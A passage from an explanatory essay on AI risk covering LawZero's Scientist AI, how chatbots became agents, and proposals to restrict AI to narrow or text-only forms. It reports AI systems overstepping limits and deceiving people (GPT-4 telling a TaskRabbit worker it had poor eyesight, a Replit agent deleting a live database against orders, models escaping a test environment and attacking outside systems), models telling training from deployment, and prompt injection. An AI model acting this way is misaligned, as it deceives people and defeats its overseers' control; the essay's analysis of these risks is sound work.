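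C_bad should be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but such accidents may not be rare, because training tends to favour simple patterns and one shared misunderstanding is simpler than thousands of separate errors.

Nobody can yet calculate either number for a real system. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Random sampling would help little, because almost every random network is useless and the bands that matter most contain competent networks.

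The argument also requires the posterior itself to be safe behind its guardrail. That holds only if the data contain enough information to recognise the harm and nobody has rigged the data or the prior. Bengio and colleagues show more simply, without C_bad, that with enough computing power the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be. But this gives no figure for how safe the predictor is when training stops early, as it always does in practice.

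### What the bound excludes

The bound covers only harmful goals that arise within the predictor, or behaviour by the predictor that looks like pursuing them, and not deliberate misuse. Someone who controlled the system could remove the guardrail and ask which changes to drug M would make it poisonous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a small group using AI to take power is probably a more likely catastrophe than people losing control of AI.

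It also excludes honest errors that aren't coordinated. If the data included too few pregnant women, the predictor might underestimate drug M's danger to them, which could hurt patients even if the predictor had no dangerous goal.

The bound also doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, or users who craft questions to fool the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

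### Experiments so far

The only experiment listed on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 did not test a Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed the internal calculations of existing language models at one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights (adjustable numbers), often answered perfectly.

Some models could also learn to tell the difference between having parts of their network switched off, which developers sometimes do during training, and having random noise added, which developers sometimes do when the model is in use. A model might therefore be able to tell whether it is in training and behave differently. This supports LawZero's case against relying on tests of behaviour, but it is not evidence that LawZero's alternative works.

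Bengio has described two experiments that would test the new training method. In one, LawZero would use it to train small models of under 10 billion weights from scratch, then compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it would retrain a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as retraining continues. The second would cost less but lose the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch.

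Measuring ability has already proved difficult. Bengio said that most freely downloadable models his team tried did worse on standard tests after even a little retraining on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A drop in score might therefore have nothing to do with LawZero's method. The team had also not yet released its software for contextualising data when he gave the interview.

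### Could goals arise anyway?

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between predicting and acting. For example, a network that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as somebody plays its top-rated move. The critic also suggested that a system trained to predict deceptive people would learn how deception works and might apply this to itself, and that if several models of the world fitted the data equally well, a superintelligence could pick the one whose answers suited it without anyone noticing.

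A defender of the approach replied that the danger depends on how closely training is tied to outcomes. A system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price is at one extreme, and a system trained only on scores for its answers is at the other. An agent could still arise by accident in the second case, but this is much less likely because training has not selected the system for skill at changing the world.

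The critic agreed that this was a spectrum and that LawZero's measures would help, but expected them to fail against superhuman abilities. Another participant pointed out that if avoiding agency made learning less efficient, developers might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power could bring agency back. Nobody has measured the net effect.

The posterior partly addresses the worry about competing models of the world, because it spreads probability across all the models that fit the data. A predictor that puts all its probability on one of them departs from its target and has a higher loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to sustain. There is a convincing case that LawZero's training is less likely to produce a dangerous agent than training that rewards outcomes. The size of the remaining risk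 depends on the two numbers in the bound.

### Knowledge the system cannot put into words

A network might contain information that its answers don't reflect. Suppose it detects a pattern in blood tests that predicts liver damage from drug M, but no English phrase describes the pattern. When a doctor asks whether the drug damages the liver, the network might still return a low probability. AI researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a network "eliciting latent knowledge".

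LawZero replies that the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and that those statements help determine the answer. A false reason would tend to be inconsistent with the probabilities of other statements, and training penalises that inconsistency. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident.

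Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't solve the whole problem. They argue that hidden knowledge could cause major harm only through many coordinated errors, which the bound makes unlikely. This argument holds only if the bound is small, and it doesn't apply to drug M, where one missed liver risk could injure many patients.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to the predictor could turn it into an agent with a simple scaffold that repeatedly asks the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then takes that action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this danger and says that preventing it will take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

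Bengio now plans to build a safe agent in a similar way, by also asking how likely each action is to cause harm. But a search for good actions also finds harmful ones that the guardrail mistakenly approves. If the guardrail approves one in 10,000 harmful actions, a program that proposes a million of them will get about 100 through.

Bengio accepts that no guardrail can withstand an agent trained to defeat it. He plans to use one network as both agent and guardrail, and to train it so that the agent does not exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty and reject actions it could not judge. He believes mathematics similar to that behind the predictor's bound can cover such an agent, but the published bound does not.

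Some critics argue that any oracle becomes an agent once people act on its advice. Defenders reply that an agent chooses outputs to bring about a result, so it would change them if it expected people to react differently. A truthful predictor gives the same answer whatever its reader intends to do, unless the forecast itself can influence the event. For example, if the probability that drug M works is 57 per cent, the predictor gives that figure both to a doctor who plans to prescribe it and to one who doesn't.

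That answer is less reassuring when people ask for plans. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. Q could only rate such a plan, so LawZero's design includes a generator to propose one. Whether a plan is safe to follow then depends on the guardrail and on readers, who may not understand the plan.

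### Ability, cost and time

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what, and so will always lag behind AIs that can explore. This is too strong, since people can run the experiments. If doctors randomly assign patients to drug M or a placebo, the records give the system evidence about the drug's effects even though it didn't run the trial. The system could also estimate which new experiment would be most informative and leave people to run it. It would probably still learn more slowly than a system that could run thousands of its own tests, at least in a field like programming, where tests are quick.

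Bengio expects the Scientist AI to match or outperform ordinary models, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn cause and effect. His interviewer doubted this, because companies would already be investing in it if that were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too busy competing to consider a different method.

Cost is a more immediate problem. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Bengio later said philanthropists had given about $35 million and that he was negotiating with governments for much more. The leading AI companies were together spending hundreds of billions. Bengio believes LawZero can afford a demonstration, but somebody else would have to pay for a full-scale system.

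A guardrail might be cheaper, though Bengio's estimates have changed. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In 2026 he said it could use less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. If it had to match the agent, a company would need to train two large models instead of one.

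The 80,000 Hours interviewer also questioned whether the project was the best use of scarce effort. If improving existing safety methods cut the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, that would be four times as valuable as cutting it from 10 per cent to zero. Bengio replied that people should do both, since nobody knows whether existing methods will work on more capable systems.

He plans to release partial results as they become ready, starting with a guardrail that is either small or made by retraining an existing model. The full agent might take years. The retrained guardrail could be ready soon enough to be useful, but the safety bound would not apply to it.

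## How text-only chatbots became agents

LawZero's researchers fear that someone could turn their predictor into an agent by adding a simple scaffold. Developers have already done this to chatbots. The language models inside today's agents still write text, as ChatGPT did when it appeared in 2022, but programs now act on much of that text before anyone reads it.

### From text to action

The scaffold sends the model the user's request, a list of commands the model may write, and the format to write them in. It runs any command it finds in the model's reply, adds the result to the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model again. When a reply contains no command, the loop ends and the scaffold shows that reply to the user.

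Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a full computer.

| Round | What the model writes | What the scaffold does | What the scaffold adds to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to list folders by size | Runs it | "old-backup 60 GB, videos 40 GB, mail 2 GB" |
| 2 | A command to delete old-backup | Runs it | "Folder deleted" |
| 3 | A command to measure free space | Runs it | "61 GB free" |
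| 4 | "I deleted an old backup, which freed 60 GB." | Shows this to the user and stops | Nothing |

A text-only chatbot could have suggested the same commands, but the user would have had to type each one and copy the results back. When they reached the second command, they might have remembered that the folder held their only copy of some family photographs.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes agents, in which the model's text determines the next step, from programs that follow fixed steps and call a model along the way. It also describes a weakness called prompt injection, which arises because anything the scaffold adds to the prompt, including text written by strangers, can influence the model. If the agent in the example opened a downloaded document containing an instruction to send the user's mail to some address, the model might write the command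 to do it.

Developers can check each command before an agent runs it, but *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no such check can be perfect for agents that can run any program. The proof uses an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. A checker would have to predict whether the first program finishes, and no method can do that for every program. With limits on memory and running time, prediction becomes possible in principle but can still take impractically long. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that can use only a few simple, fixed commands, so developers can avoid the problem by offering fewer tools, though this makes the agent less useful.

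### What text can reach

Text can trigger a very wide range of actions because people have built computers to take instructions in it. Programs, web addresses, database commands and payment orders are all text. A model can even click a mouse by writing the coordinates of a point on the screen, which the scaffold then clicks. By contrast, a scaffold attached to a classifier with two labels can do at most two different things, and its programmer has to choose both in advance.

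People also take instructions in text. In early 2023, researchers testing GPT-4 before its release gave it a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 wrote messages asking a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. The researchers carried out the steps in the web browser, since the model could only write. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, cites the episode as a sign that language models already take initiative.

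Some services now let AI agents hire people. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets people list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the listings, describe a job and arrange payment through a software connection. Typical jobs include collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending events. When a *Wired* reporter signed up that month, the few jobs on offer were mostly publicity for AI companies.

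A worker hired by an AI agent can refuse a task, but is a worse safeguard than a user who asked for a plan and can read all of it. Someone paid to collect a parcel sees only that errand. An agent, or a person using one, could divide a harmful project into errands that each look innocent, and the workers would have no reason to discuss them with each other. The agent needs money to hire anyone, so its owner can prevent this by not giving it any.

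### From ChatGPT to computer use

The change took about three years, and each step connected the model's text to something new.

| Date | Release | What the text could now do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Appear on the user's screen |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plug-ins | Search the web, run code and use outside services such as travel sites |
| March 2023 | Auto-GPT, a free program by an outside developer | Keep a loop going towards a goal |
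| June 2023 | Function calling for OpenAI's business customers | Start any function a customer's software offered |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Move a pointer, click and type |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Fill in forms and place orders in a web browser |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | Edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Browse, run code and use outside services within one task |

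Auto-GPT appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, but it often repeated the same steps without making progress. A scaffold alone was not enough, because small mistakes add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has only about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 50 steps. At 99.5 per cent per step, the chance is about 78 per cent. Developers made agents reliable mostly by improving the models, partly through reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools. The models still produced text, but they had become much better at writing text for a machine to act on.

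By 2026 agents were doing much of the programming at AI companies. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in 2024, 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and 75 per cent by April 2026. Google's chief executive said engineers had moved from prompting an AI for pieces of code to supervising teams of agents.

### How much work runs unaided

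Agents can write most of the code and still need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

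Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. It also reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

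Google DeepMind tracked the share of code changes that staff hand over entirely to an agent in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name. The share was 7.5 per cent in April and 11.9 per cent in September, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of changes, and they checked every change before release. The company judged from a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists that there was no significant overall speed-up of its AI research.

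The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts successes among tasks that researchers chose to give an agent, while Google DeepMind counts all code changes, including those nobody would think of delegating. Both sets of figures show that agents do more by themselves than they did in the spring, and that people still do much of the work.

### The cost of waiting for a person

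The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to expect agents to replace tools. The first is economic. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast. This can't exceed 1/h, however large s is. For example, if human review takes up half of the total time, eliminating every other delay only doubles the speed.

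Suppose an AI model takes an hour to write some code and a person takes another hour to review it. If a better model needs only a minute, the total falls from 120 minutes to 61. Dropping the review would have doubled the speed with the first model, but with the better one it would make the process 61 times as fast. So the better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer.

Gwern also argues that people can eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players could consult a computer before each move. Good human players helped a lot at first, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

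Figures from AI companies support the arithmetic. If the 88 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes that people steer took as long as ever, handing the rest to AI would make the work at most 14 per cent faster (1/0.88 is about 1.14). The real gain is probably larger, because AI also writes most of the code in those changes. But review can still hold up a great deal of finished work. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) describes agents rewriting more than 800,000 lines of one Google system in a safer programming language, all of which still had to go through audits, tests and review. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a working year.

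Evidence from Anthropic suggests agents can speed up research even while people remain involved. A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited agents with helping the company release four models in seven weeks, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the effect is very recent or faster releases don't mean faster research.

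Gwern correctly predicted the direction of change, as did Yudkowsky in the 2012 dispute. Gwern also acknowledged that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents. Genewein and colleagues expect that any tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them too.

Programs can act without a person approving each decision and still have limits. In high-frequency trading, one of Gwern's main examples, programs place orders within microseconds, too fast for a person to approve them, so trading firms instead restrict which orders a program may place. When such limits fail, a firm can lose a lot of money quickly. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

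### Does acting make an AI more capable?

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can always choose to just answer, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting does not help. Acting also lets it collect the information it most needs.

Suppose an engineer knows that a glue fails somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within a degree. A system that receives test results at random temperatures needs roughly 1,000 tests, but one that chooses its own tests can start at 500 degrees and halve the range each time, so it needs only 10, because 2^10 is 1,024. Real problems are rarely this neat, but choosing the data can save a lot of effort.

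AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016, is Gwern's best example. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it a strong player. Then it played against itself and learned from winning and losing, which made it better than human players and led it to positions that never appeared in the records.

Recent models support this argument for tasks whose results a computer can score. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that Gemini models now generate some of their own training data and explore solutions that human data does not contain. Agents also control some of the computing power used to develop Gemini and run experiments with it. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes a smaller case. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI,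 had spent months adjusting the training of a small language model by hand, but an agent working overnight found improvements he had missed. He concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever success can be measured objectively, but he did not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

A test of open-ended research supports his caution. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. In this test, freedom to act did not make up for poor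 judgement about what to try, though two papers are a small sample and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts.

Gwern's second argument is also incomplete as a case against restricting output, because many of the actions in the essay happen inside the computer, such as choosing which examples to study or how long to work on a hard question. A developer can allow all of these during training and still release a system that only displays answers. AlphaGo, for example, learned by acting, but in its matches it only displayed its moves on a screen, and a person placed the stones on the board.

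Language models also learn a great deal from existing text, without acting. According to GoogleWatchBlog, Kavukcuoglu says that human data remains essential for keeping Gemini useful. So the economic argument better explains why chatbots became agents. A developer could keep a model text-only and still give it most of the benefits of learning by trial and error, though that training might also give it goals that the restriction would not remove.

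### Damage without a person in between

When a text-only chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can usually ask again. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* contrasts this with an agent whose action makes its goal impossible to achieve, for example by deleting a file needed for the rest of the task. If even one command in 10,000 did irreversible damage, a company whose agents ran 10,000 commands a day would have about a 63 per cent chance of such damage each day.

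In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. He later recovered the data. A text-only chatbot could have written the same command, but the customer would have had to run it himself.

Anthropic had a cheaper failure that year when it let an agent run a small shop in its office. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the agent sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up, so the shop could not receive their money. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. A shopkeeper who only took advice from a chatbot would probably have noticed both mistakes.

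People can also use agents to do harm deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. A text-only model could have given the group much the same advice, but the group would have needed far more skilled labour to act on it, which would have limited the scale of the attack more than its method.

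In the most worrying incidents of 2026, AI models did damage that nobody had asked for. In July, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models. Finance.ua's *OpenAI заявила, что создала ИИ-стажера* reports this and a later case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German programmers' forum. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The news digest *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had hacked into three outside organisations.

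A text-only model could not have done any of this without someone to run its commands, and OpenAI's staff would almost certainly not have attacked Hugging Face on a model's advice. This is the best evidence for restricting models to text. It also shows that giving a model tools inside a sealed environment is different from giving it no tools, because a model that can run code can try one way out after another without having to persuade a person, as a model with no tools must.

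These reports do not show how often agents cause damage. Infobae reports that in October, OpenAI's researchers each used agents to do the equivalent of 5.7 working days of labour per calendar day, and most of that work never makes the news. People also delete databases by mistake, and nobody has published a good comparison of how often people and agents do so on similar work. But the incidents are enough to reject the idea that having a person between a model's text and the resulting action makes no difference.

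### How long the restriction lasts

A company that sells access to a text-only model can control the model but not what customers do with its replies. Any customer can write a scaffold that acts on the replies, and the basic loop takes only a few dozen lines of code. Somebody connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020. The company could ban customers who use scaffolds, but it would struggle to identify them, because a programmer who pastes an error message into a chat and asks for the next command sends much the same text as a scaffold does.

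A user can also remove the restriction without writing any code, by copying every command from a chatbot and running it unread. This does the same thing as a scaffold, only more slowly. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, which restores some of the protection, but people get tired of answering. Some Claude Code users turn the requests off with a setting called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

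An AI that can only give advice may advise removing that restriction, as with the plan for curing cancer that included building an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most useful resources, so an AI that looks for the most effective plan may well recommend that it be allowed to carry out the plan itself.

Developers have the strongest reasons to remove the text-only restriction, since customers pay for finished work. OpenAI announced plug-ins less than four months after it released ChatGPT. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having help from a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Staff and customers would lose these capabilities if a company went back to text-only models.

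Some limits last longer because the person who wants the AI to act doesn't control them. A bank can require customers to confirm large payments by telephone, whatever software placed the order. An employer can give agents a copy of a database instead of the original, and keep backups where no agent can reach them. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, whether or not anyone has added a scaffold. But each measure protects only the organisation that adopts it, and an agent looking for a way in can move on to an organisation that hasn't.

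## Proposals to build only narrow AI while others can build general AI

A company that keeps its own AI narrow, or limits it to text, still shares the world with companies that build general-purpose agents. This leads to an objection that would hold even if the restriction worked perfectly:

1. A restriction lowers the risk from the system it applies to.
2. The total risk of a catastrophe depends on every powerful AI system in the world.
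3. A narrow system cannot stop other developers from building general ones.
4. Restricting one system therefore leaves most of the total risk in place.

Few people would dispute the first two statements. Most replies challenge the third.

### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers work independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with its AI. Nobody knows the real figure, but the arithmetic is similar for any small one. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18.3 per cent. If one developer makes its AI perfectly safe, that falls to 1 − 0.98^9, or about 16.6 per cent. Over ten years, the risk would fall from about 87 to 84 per cent.

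Real developers are neither independent nor equally dangerous, and this can change the result a great deal.

| Assumption | Total yearly risk at first | After one developer makes its AI safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent developers at 2% each | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| Ten developers at 2% each, whose AIs all fail in the same years | 2% | 2% |
| A leader at 10% and nine others at 0.5% each, and the leader becomes safe | 14.0% | 4.4% |
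| Ten at 2% each, but the other nine then rise to 2.2% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| Ten at 2% each, but the other nine then fall to 1% | 18.3% | 8.6% |

Developers train similar networks by similar methods, so a dangerous flaw in one company's AI may well exist in the others'. In the extreme case, all the AIs would fail together, and fixing one would not reduce the risk. By contrast, a company far ahead of its rivals may account for most of the risk, and restricting its AI would then help a lot.

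Developers also react to one another. If customers leave the cautious company, its rivals may have more money and less patience, and even a small rise in their risk cancels nearly all of the benefit. But if the cautious company produces something that halves everyone else's risk, the benefit is nearly five times that of making its own AI safe. The value of building only narrow AI therefore depends largely on how much it can reduce the risk from other developers' AIs.

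### Too weak to be dangerous

Yudkowsky thought that building only narrow AI could do almost nothing. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from June 2022, he predicted that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, about five others would be able to as well. The first would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", an act drastic enough to stop all the others. He used destroying the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, as a stand-in example.

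People often suggested to him that developers use AI only for some task that sounded safe. He answered that either the task needed an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, or doing it would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He thought any system powerful enough to end the danger would itself be dangerous, and he took people's failure to name an exception as evidence for this.

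This is a strong argument against expecting one safe system to end the danger by itself, but a weaker one against combining several modest measures that each reduce it. Halving the risk from nine rivals would be well worth doing, even though it would not be a pivotal act. The essay also gave little weight to the possibility that governments would step in. Yudkowsky has since called for an international ban on training the most powerful systems, which people would enforce by ordinary means such as inspecting data centres.

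Early work on oracles drew a related complaint in an online discussion. One participant objected that several papers, including *Thinking inside the box*, discussed only whether people could contain an oracle, as if that would be enough to make everyone safe. Another replied that all the serious researchers already knew it wasn't enough. According to this participant, those researchers thought it would be a disaster if several organisations had oracles for a long time, and they were asking whether a group with the only oracle could save the world in six months. The participant said they did not publish this because it would sound like a request to let them run the universe.

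If that reply is accurate, the plan called for a safe oracle and for its owners to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. That would address the third premise, but the world would then depend on the intentions of a very small group.

### A rule that auditors could check

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes wrote *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He assumed that researchers could build a capable and honest oracle, and asked whether it would be pointless because others would build agents anyway. He thought this objection was backwards.

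He observed that every safe design has a less safe rival that can do more. For example, an agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that ignores them. Whichever safe design people prefer, they will therefore have to agree at some point not to build the more powerful one. Oracles could already help invent technology and improve human decisions, so he saw no reason to go beyond them.

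Byrnes gave two reasons why an agreement would be easier at that point. First, the rule could be very simple: an AGI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen. Outside auditors would have some chance of checking this, whereas a rule that agents must have a "low impact" would lead to endless arguments about how low is low enough. Second, an oracle would be harder to misuse. A rogue employee could delete the code that makes a cautious agent ask permission, but turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, though Byrnes was unsure how much more.

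Language models turned out to need only a short scaffold. The simple rule has fared better, but auditors would have to check customers' programs as well as the developer's data centre. Byrnes added a note in 2022 saying that the post contained some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

His argument still has an advantage over proposals for narrow AI, because limiting the form of an AI's output does not require anyone to decide how general the AI is. However, Byrnes wanted to ban only AGI agents and keep narrow robots and automated systems, and he admitted he did not know where to draw the line between them.

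### Tools for defence and oversight

A narrow system might also reduce the harm that other people's AIs can do. The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes a national programme in which AI tools rewrite existing software so that a computer can prove it secure. He also wants governments to fund better methods of proving facts about AI systems, for instance that a person can always switch one off. Such proofs already work for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will extend them to much larger programs.

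Secure software protects its owner against an attack by any developer's AI, whether or not that developer cooperates. Safety tools for AI developers, however, help only if developers adopt them. LawZero's plan to offer its Scientist AI as a guardrail has this limitation. In the example of ten developers, suppose one is perfectly safe and five of the other nine adopt a tool that halves their risk. The total risk then falls from 16.6 to 12.3 per cent, and most of what remains comes from the four that did not adopt it.

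Narrow tools may also not be the best ones for this work. For example, the agents that rewrote a Google system in a safer programming language were based on a general-purpose model. A company that built only narrow AI might have to buy its defences from the companies whose general AI it was worried about.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to stop all developers from building AGI and superintelligence, rather than relying on one careful company to hold back. Developers could still build what he calls tool AI. The third premise would then no longer apply, because other developers would be under the same limits.

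Aguirre separates three properties. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight. Generality distinguishes a general-purpose model from a narrow one. Intelligence is how well the system does the tasks it is best at, and he counts it as strong once it reaches the level of a human expert. He thinks the greatest danger lies in systems strong in all three, a combination that only people had when he wrote. His rules become stricter as a system combines more of these properties.

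| Strong in | Example | What Aguirre would require |
|---|---|---|
| None | Siri | Nothing |
| One | AlphaFold (intelligence), GPT-4 (generality) | Possibly a safety case before release, depending on the use |
| Two | MuZero, a program that taught itself several games | Registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release |
| Three | None in March 2025 | Government approval before training, and a guaranteed limit on the risk before release |
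| Any, if it exceeds a computing limit | None in March 2025 | A ban until countries agree to raise the limit |

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a set level. Aguirre would in principle allow even a full AGI if its developer could guarantee this, but he believes nobody can with current methods.

The table permits a self-driving car to be autonomous and a protein model to be superhuman because both are narrow. It also permits a highly capable general system to answer questions if it is "passive", which is the closest Aguirre comes to an output restriction. But a passive system must have very little ability to act or complete complex tasks by itself, even after modest modification. Attaching a scaffold is a modest modification, so although Aguirre did not count GPT-4 as strongly autonomous, a text-only version of one of today's best models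 would probably not count as passive.

He accepts that the properties are hard to separate, since increasing one a lot tends to increase the others. He suggests training general systems to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. He also makes an exception for dangerous subjects, where even a narrow, passive system, such as an expert virology system, could belong in a stricter category. This fits the evidence from drug-design models.

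### Counting calculations

Regulators could argue for years about whether a system is general, so Aguirre also proposes limits on computation, which mostly require counting. He would allow at most 10^27 FLOP (additions or multiplications) for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the training limit is about 50 times that. AlphaFold took roughly a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, and narrow scientific models like it would be far below the limit.

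The count covers every calculation that could have affected the model's output. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, and under this rule the small model's total includes the large one's. Without the rule, a company could train an enormous model in secret and release only a small model trained on its answers.

Enforcement would depend on chips, which are much harder to copy than software. One company makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and another manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre proposes giving chips security features like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone remotely. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working when its licence ran out. Regulators could check where a chip is by timing its replies to signed messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at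 most 1,500 kilometres away.

He would change liability rules first, because legislation to create a regulator takes years. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the victim did not prove fault. A victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. The ordinary rules would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would give companies a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three properties.

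Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and it is useless if the harm is human extinction. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest risks and that regulation will have to do so instead.

In the last part of the plan, the United States would ask companies to halt training runs above the limit, then introduce licences, and then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips or host AI development. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the limits, and members would withhold advanced chips from countries that did not join. Aguirre thinks the United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, that they did not want superintelligence. He concedes that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they badly want have a poor record.

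Better training methods would also weaken the limit. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needed ten times the permitted amount would fit under the limit after about two and a half years. The agency could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually have to regulate fairly ordinary computers. The plan is therefore better at delaying general AI than at preventing it permanently, and Aguirre largely presents it that way.

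### Microsoft's voluntary version

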